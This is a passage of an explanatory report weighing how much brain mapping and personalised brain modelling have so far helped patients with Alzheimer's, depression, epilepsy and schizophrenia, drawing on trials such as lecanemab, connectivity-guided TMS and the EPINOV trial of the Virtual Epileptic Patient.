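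The early loss of somatostatin neurons has held up fairly well. Gabitto and colleagues found similar changes in a second area of the same brains. They then reanalysed ten earlier datasets, from more than 700 other donors, using the same cell types. Such comparisons had been difficult because the original teams had labelled their cells differently (Travaglini 2025, *Cellular and molecular changes in a unified and integrated single cell atlas*). Only two of the ten datasets were large enough to check changes in cell numbers. Those two confirmed 8 of the 34 changes that the Seattle team had found in the second area, including five in somatostatin neurons. For oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate axons, they showed the opposite of the Seattle result.

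The basic finding is also older than the atlas. In 1980, researchers reported low somatostatin in the cortex of Alzheimer's patients, and *Somatostatin in Aging*, a recent review, describes a study that found 47 percent fewer somatostatin cells in the temporal cortex. The atlas showed more specifically that only some types of somatostatin neuron are vulnerable, and that these are mostly in the upper layers of the cortex. Recordings from tissue that surgeons had removed from people without Alzheimer's showed that these types also respond differently to electrical current.

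With this atlas, drug developers can ask a better question, which is why these particular neurons die first. The atlas doesn't yet give them a drug, because it can't show whether losing the neurons drives the disease or is an early side effect. *An integrated, multiregional, and multimodal cell atlas of Alzheimer’s disease* (Travaglini, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to several brain regions. Such atlases help emulation by cataloguing the brain's cell types, but they don't map the connections between neurons.

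### Counting synapses in diseased brains

The loss of synapses seems to be closely tied to dementia. In 1991 Robert Terry and colleagues examined brain tissue from 15 people who had died with Alzheimer's and compared the results with their scores on mental tests. The amount of a synaptic protein in the frontal cortex correlated with the scores much more strongly than the number of plaques or tangles did.

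In 2018 a team in Madrid used electron microscopy to count synapses in the transentorhinal cortex, one of the first areas Alzheimer's disease affects. To their surprise, synapses were about as densely packed in Alzheimer's patients as in people without the disease. But the area had become much thinner in the patients, so the total number of synapses had fallen sharply. A perfect wiring map of one small block from such a brain might therefore show a normal density of synapses.

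Experiments in mice point to a possible cause of synapse loss in Alzheimer's disease. In 2016 Soyon Hong and colleagues reported that synapses in mice bred to develop amyloid plaques began to disappear before the plaques formed. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, were removing them with the help of complement proteins, which normally mark microbes for destruction. When the team blocked these proteins, the mice lost fewer synapses. Complement proteins are therefore a plausible drug target, although many treatments that helped such mice have failed in people.

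Doctors can also estimate synapse density in living patients by injecting a radioactive tracer that binds to a synaptic protein and then scanning the brain. A Yale team did this in 2018 with 10 people with Alzheimer's or its early stages and 11 without. The signal from the hippocampus was about 41 percent lower in the patients. The scan can't distinguish single synapses, but a drug trial could use it to check whether a treatment preserves synapses overall.

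These studies answered their questions by comparing small samples or coarse scans from several individuals, without tracing a complete circuit, so they cost much less than a connectome.

### The treatments that reached patients

Lecanemab and donanemab, two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain, slow decline in people with early Alzheimer's. Their large placebo-controlled trials used the same 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, on which higher scores are worse.

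| Antibody | Participants | Length | Worsening, drug v placebo | Brain swelling on scans, drug v placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 18 months | 1.21 v 1.66 points | 12.6% v 1.7% |
| Donanemab | 1,736 | 76 weeks | 1.72 v 2.42 points | 24.0% v 2.1% |

Lecanemab slowed decline by 27 percent and donanemab by 29 percent, but the absolute differences were only 0.45 and 0.70 points. Doctors disagree about whether patients or their families would notice differences that small. Most cases of brain swelling caused no symptoms, though the donanemab investigators attributed three deaths to the treatment.

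Cell atlases and connectomes did not contribute to the discovery of these drugs. In 1984 George Glenner and Caine Wong isolated amyloid-beta from the blood vessels of patients' brains and worked out part of its amino acid sequence. Geneticists then found families in which mutations affecting amyloid caused Alzheimer's at an early age. In 1999 researchers showed that vaccinating mice against amyloid prevented plaques. Lecanemab was developed from research on a Swedish family with one such mutation.

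The trials depended on a different kind of brain imaging, PET scans that detect a radioactive tracer that sticks to amyloid. Investigators used the scans to choose participants and to confirm that the drugs were clearing amyloid. The scans show where amyloid has accumulated but not how neurons connect.

### Stimulation aimed by a scan

Psychiatrists already use connectivity maps to guide transcranial magnetic stimulation, which changes brain activity with magnetic pulses delivered through the scalp. For depression, clinicians usually aim at the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and find the spot by measuring the head. With a connectivity scan, they can choose a spot for each patient. The patient lies still in a functional MRI scanner, and software searches for the part of this area whose activity most reliably falls when activity rises in the subgenual cingulate, a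 deeper region involved in mood.

The best-known version is an intensive treatment developed at Stanford. According to the review *Advancing Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for Depression*, patients receive ten sessions a day for five days, and 90.5 percent went into remission in a first trial without a control group. *Stanford Neuromodulation Therapy (SNT)* (2022) then compared the treatment with sham stimulation, and *Stanford neuromodulation therapy for treatment-resistant depression* (Kratter, Austelle and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in a larger group. *Connectivity-guided accelerated theta burst stimulation as augmentation for inpatient treatment-resistant depression* (Müller, Onken and colleagues, 2026), by a German team, tested a milder schedule of three sessions a day for ten days in hospital patients.

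Two other trials tested whether the connectivity scan itself helps. *Connectivity-guided intermittent theta burst versus repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Morriss, Briley and colleagues, 2024) reports a British trial that compared scan-guided stimulation with ordinary stimulation at the standard site. Mass General Brigham's *Personalized Brain Imaging May Improve Outcomes for Treatment-Resistant Depression* describes an American trial that gave everyone the accelerated treatment and varied only how clinicians chose the stimulation site.

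In the table, "response" means at least a 50 percent fall in the depression score.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Guided group v comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stanford Neuromodulation Therapy (SNT)* | 29 | Sham | Average score down 52.5% v 11.1% at 4 weeks |
| Kratter and colleagues | 48 | Sham | Remission 50.0% v 20.8% at 1 month |
| Müller and colleagues | 51 | Sham | Response 42.3% v 13.0% after 2 weeks |
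| Morriss and colleagues | 255 | Standard site | Response 34.6% v 30.4% at 26 weeks |
| Mass General Brigham | 40 | Spot chosen by measuring the scalp | Response 80% v 60% at 1 month |

The sham-controlled trials are good evidence that the whole treatment works, at least for a few weeks, but they are too small to show how well. In the 2026 Stanford trial, 12 of 24 treated patients went into remission, compared with 5 of 24 in the sham group. That is a difference of 29 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 55 points. The 78.6 percent remission rate often cited from the first sham-controlled trial counts anyone who was in remission at any time in the month after treatment, so it isn't comparable with the 50 percent in the later trial.

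These trials can't show that the scan helped, because the sham groups received neither the intense stimulation nor the careful aiming. The British trial is the largest test of aiming, and it found almost no difference between its groups. The guided group did 0.31 points better on a standard depression scale, with a confidence interval from 1.87 points better to 1.24 points worse. This rules out the 3-point difference that Morriss and colleagues considered clinically important. Both groups improved by about 8 points and stayed better for six months, which is impressive for people whose current depression had typically lasted six years. But the trial had no sham group, so we can't tell how much of that improvement was due to the stimulation.

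The British result doesn't settle whether other ways of aiming the pulses would help. The team chose the spot by its connection with the insula rather than with the subgenual cingulate, and the two groups received different patterns of pulses. The comparison group also had a structural MRI scan to locate the standard site accurately. The American trial was a cleaner test, and its guided group had a significantly larger fall in depression scores. But if the two groups were equal in size, the response rates amount to 16 people against 12. The trial took place at a single centre, and three of the investigators have applied for a patent on related methods.

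The results are weaker for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The meta-analysis *Neuroimaging-Guided Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* pooled randomised trials and found no significant overall benefit over sham stimulation. Results tended towards a benefit in trials where the target was based on each patient's own connectivity, but there were too few of these trials to be sure.

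Even if guided stimulation proves better, it would support emulation only weakly. The maps show which regions tend to be active together, but this can happen because a third region drives both. Each point in a typical scan also averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The maps can therefore help a psychiatrist decide where to hold a magnet, but they don't show a modeller which neurons connect to each other.

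### Electrodes inside the brain

Deep brain stimulation is more closely tied to the brain-mapping programmes, because BRAIN has paid for some of the trials. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current continuously. In 2023 a team including Helen Mayberg, who pioneered the treatment for depression, reported on ten patients with electrodes near the subgenual cingulate. After 24 weeks nine had responded and seven were in remission. The implants also recorded brain activity, and the researchers used machine learning to find a signal that distinguished sickness from stable recovery. A doctor could use such a signal to decide whether a patient who has a bad week needs more current.

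The lack of a sham group matters a great deal in this field. In an earlier industry trial, 90 patients received implants in the same region, but for six months only 60 had them switched on. The response rate was 20 percent with stimulation and 17 percent without, and the company stopped recruiting. About half the patients had responded after two years of open treatment, so the stimulation may work slowly, but by then the trial had no control group.

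Supporters also blame poor electrode placement. Surgeons had relied on anatomical landmarks, but later work suggested that the electrode has to reach a place where several bundles of fibres meet. In 2018 a group that used MRI to locate these bundles in each patient reported that 9 of 11 had responded after a year, again without a control group. If a sham-controlled trial confirms this result, mapping will have helped make a failed treatment effective.

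### Models of individual patients

The most advanced brain model in medicine is for epilepsy, which is neither dementia nor a mental illness. About 30 percent of people with epilepsy don't respond to drugs, and some of them have surgery to remove the tissue where their seizures start. Around 40 percent of drug-resistant patients still have seizures after surgery, according to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, often because surgeons missed part of that tissue. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille developed the model, called the Virtual Epileptic Patient, to help find this tissue.

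The modellers build one for each patient:

1. They divide an MRI scan of the brain into 162 regions.
2. They use a second type of MRI to estimate how strongly bundles of fibres connect each pair of regions.
3. They give every region the same equations for starting, sustaining and ending a seizure.
4. They adjust how excitable each region is until the model's seizures resemble those recorded from electrodes in the patient's brain.
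5. They identify the most excitable regions as the likely source, and can remove regions from the model to see whether the seizures stop.

A simplified version has two equations for each region i:

dx_i/dt = 1 − x_i³ − 2x_i² − z_i + 3.1

dz_i/dt = (1/τ) · [4(x_i − e_i) − z_i − K · Σ C_ij (x_j − x_i)]

Here x_i is the region's fast activity, and z_i is a variable that ends a seizure as it rises and changes slowly because τ is large. C_ij is the strength of the link from region j, and K scales all the links. The modellers want to find e_i, the region's excitability. If e_i is high enough, seizures start there spontaneously. If e_i is a little lower, the region joins a seizure only when its neighbours' activity pushes z_i down.

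Each region of cortex in the Virtual Epileptic Patient represents roughly 100 million neurons, so the model is a personalised simulation and far from an emulation. Jirsa told MedicalExpo that recreating a brain exactly isn't possible today, and isn't necessary for understanding how it works on a large scale. He is probably right as far as epilepsy surgery is concerned, because surgeons remove tissue by the cubic centimetre.

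*Delineating epileptogenic networks using brain imaging data and personalized modeling* reports that, in 53 past patients, about 60 percent of the regions the method identified were also in the zone that doctors had identified. Twenty-five of the patients had surgery. In those who became free of seizures, surgeons had left in place an average of 2.8 percent of the regions the method identified, compared with 40.7 percent in those who still had seizures. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* notes that the remaining regions may have been causing the continued seizures.

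That is encouraging, but larger operations could produce the same pattern. A surgeon who removes more tissue will remove more of any set of suspected regions, and may also be more likely to stop the seizures. Only a trial in which surgeons see the model's results before operating can show whether the model helps.

Investigators in the EPINOV trial planned to recruit 356 patients at 11 French centres, and doctors considered the model's suggestions when planning surgery. Recruitment and treatment are over, but investigators wait a year after each operation before calling a patient seizure-free. EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to end in late 2026, with analysis to follow. The commercial version of the software will need further testing before hospitals can use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*,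 still class such models as largely investigational, and warn that greater confidence about where seizures start doesn't necessarily make more patients seizure-free.

The evidence for schizophrenia is at an earlier stage. Between 30 and 50 percent of patients respond inadequately to existing antipsychotics, according to EBRAINS's *Virtual Brain Twin*, and CORDIS's *Virtual Brain Twin for personalised treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* describes the choice of drug as trial and error. The European Union gave €10 million to a project that started in January 2024 to build models that would help doctors choose. A trial in Marseille and Munich should begin in early 2027. There is no such trial for dementia, which EBRAINS mentions as a condition the method could extend to if the schizophrenia work succeeds.

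Extending brain modelling from epilepsy to psychiatry is difficult. Seizures are visible in electrical recordings, so modellers can compare a simulated seizure with a real one, but psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia from what people believe, perceive and do. *Digital Twin Brain*, a 2026 paper on modelling individual patients, lists this gap between biology and behaviour as the first challenge for the field. Jirsa told MedicalExpo that his group can study how activity changes in a model but can't access a patient's thoughts.

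It is also unclear what the fitted parameters mean. D’Angelo, Gandini Wheeler-Kingshott and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual brain models*, ask whether a model's parameters can identify physiological features of a brain at all. In the epilepsy model, a region might need a high e_i because its inhibitory neurons have died, because its ion channels are faulty, or because the scan underestimated its connections. A surgeon can act without knowing which explanation is right, but a doctor choosing a drug probably needs to know.

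No trial has yet shown that a personalised brain model improves patients' outcomes, in epilepsy or any other condition, and the EPINOV trial will be the first serious test.

### Testing drugs in software

A working emulation could in theory do much more for medicine than these models. The Allen Institute suggests that scientists could use a digital brain to run many virtual experiments, screen new drugs for safety and effectiveness, and study Alzheimer's, addiction and psychiatric disorders. This would be useful because psychiatric drugs often fail only after years of trials. Experimenters could also run the same emulated brain with and without a drug, which would give a more exact comparison than any trial in people can.

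Software drug testing already works for the narrower question of whether a drug is likely to cause dangerous heart rhythms. Some drugs do this by blocking ion channels in heart cells. In a programme that the US Food and Drug Administration helped to lead, researchers measured how 28 drugs affected several of these channels, then used the results in a model of a human heart cell to sort the drugs by risk. They used 12 of the drugs to set the thresholds between risk groups and the other 16 to test them. It helped that the researchers already knew the mechanism and which drugs had harmed people, and could measure each drug's effect on each channel.

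To test an antidepressant in a simulated brain, a modeller would need to know how serotonin spreads, which of its many receptors each cell carries, and how the circuits adapt. Within hours, common antidepressants block the removal of serotonin from the space between neurons, but patients usually take weeks to feel better. A model that ran for a few simulated seconds would capture the first effect but not the later improvement.

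| What a drug test would need | What current models contain |
|---|---|
| The receptors on each type of cell, and how the drug binds to them | The fly model has only a strength and a sign for each connection. Blue Brain's rat models include a few common receptors. |
| Release, spread and removal of neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine | Mostly absent, or fixed at one level |
| Changes in synapses over days and weeks | The fly model and the most detailed worm model have fixed synapses. |
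| Ageing, protein deposits, immune cells and blood vessels | Absent from the whole-brain models of worms and flies, and from the epilepsy model |
| Absorption and breakdown of the drug, and the effects of other illnesses | Absent from all of these brain models |

*From fragmented neurotechnologies to closed-loop brain health systems* argues that a clinically useful model must also include factors outside the brain, such as inflammation, diabetes, kidney function and other medicines. Two people with identical brains could need different doses of a drug because their livers break it down at different speeds.

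Even a very good brain emulation might be of little use for testing Alzheimer's drugs such as lecanemab. This antibody removes amyloid with the help of immune cells, and its main danger is swelling or bleeding around blood vessels. An accurate copy of someone's neurons and synapses would not include amyloid, immune cells or blood vessels. The modeller would have to add the disease, and so would already need to know how amyloid harms neurons, which is one of the things researchers hoped to learn.

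Such a test would also be expensive. At the estimated $40,000 an hour for a human emulation, 18 months of simulated life would cost about $530 million, and running the same brain with and without the drug would double that. Cheaper computing would lower the cost, but researchers would still need to emulate many people, because a drug that helps one patient may not help another.

Simulating the effects of drugs is a more modest use that could come much sooner. Researchers can already remove a channel or a transmitter from a model of a small circuit and compare the result with a drug's effect in an animal. To justify larger claims, modellers could predict the results of finished drug trials, including failed ones, without being told the outcomes. Nobody has done this with anything close to a whole-brain emulation.

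### Decades of neuroscience and little change for patients

Critics say the wait for benefits has already been too long. Thomas Insel complained that some $20 billion of research had done little for people with mental illness, and his view carries weight because he ran the institute that spent the money. The American suicide rate rose by about 37 percent between 2000 and 2018. Suicide also depends on guns, drugs, money and access to care, so the rise doesn't show that the research failed. But much better treatments would probably have had some visible effect on figures like these.

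Defenders answer that medical research is slow to reach patients. A 2011 review by Zoë Slote Morris and colleagues found that studies often put the delay at about 17 years, though they measured it in different ways. A 2008 analysis by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that, for treatments that became prominent, a median of 24 years passed between the first discovery and the influential clinical study. The amyloid antibodies took longer. Glenner and Wong's work came 39 years before lecanemab's full approval in 2023. By these standards it is too early to judge BRAIN, which made its first grants in 2014. A delay of 17 to 24 years would put the benefits between 2031 and 2038.

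The weakness of this reply is that those delays come from research that succeeded, and most promising findings never reach patients. In an earlier study, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed 101 basic-science papers from around 1980 whose authors had clearly promised a new treatment or test. About two decades later, five had led to an approved treatment, and doctors were using only one of those widely.

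The newest type of schizophrenia drug depended on basic research, but not on a cell atlas or a connectome. In September 2024 American regulators approved a combination of xanomeline and trospium, the first antipsychotic in decades to work in a new way. In one trial with 252 patients, a score of symptoms fell by 21.2 points with the drug and 11.6 with placebo. Xanomeline acts on muscarinic receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, and drug companies could not have designed it without basic research on those receptors. They were looking for an Alzheimer's drug, and found its possible use against psychosis by luck when it seemed to reduce patients' hallucinations and delusions in a trial in the 1990s. It took more than two decades to solve the problem of its side effects by adding trospium, which blocks xanomeline's action outside the brain.

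Supporters of brain mapping could answer the critics before the 2030s. If the atlases are leading towards treatments, companies should soon begin trials of drugs designed to protect the somatostatin neurons that disappear early in Alzheimer's, or to act on another target the atlases revealed. Until they do, the strongest evidence that any brain map helps psychiatric patients comes from a few small trials of where to aim magnetic stimulation of the brain.
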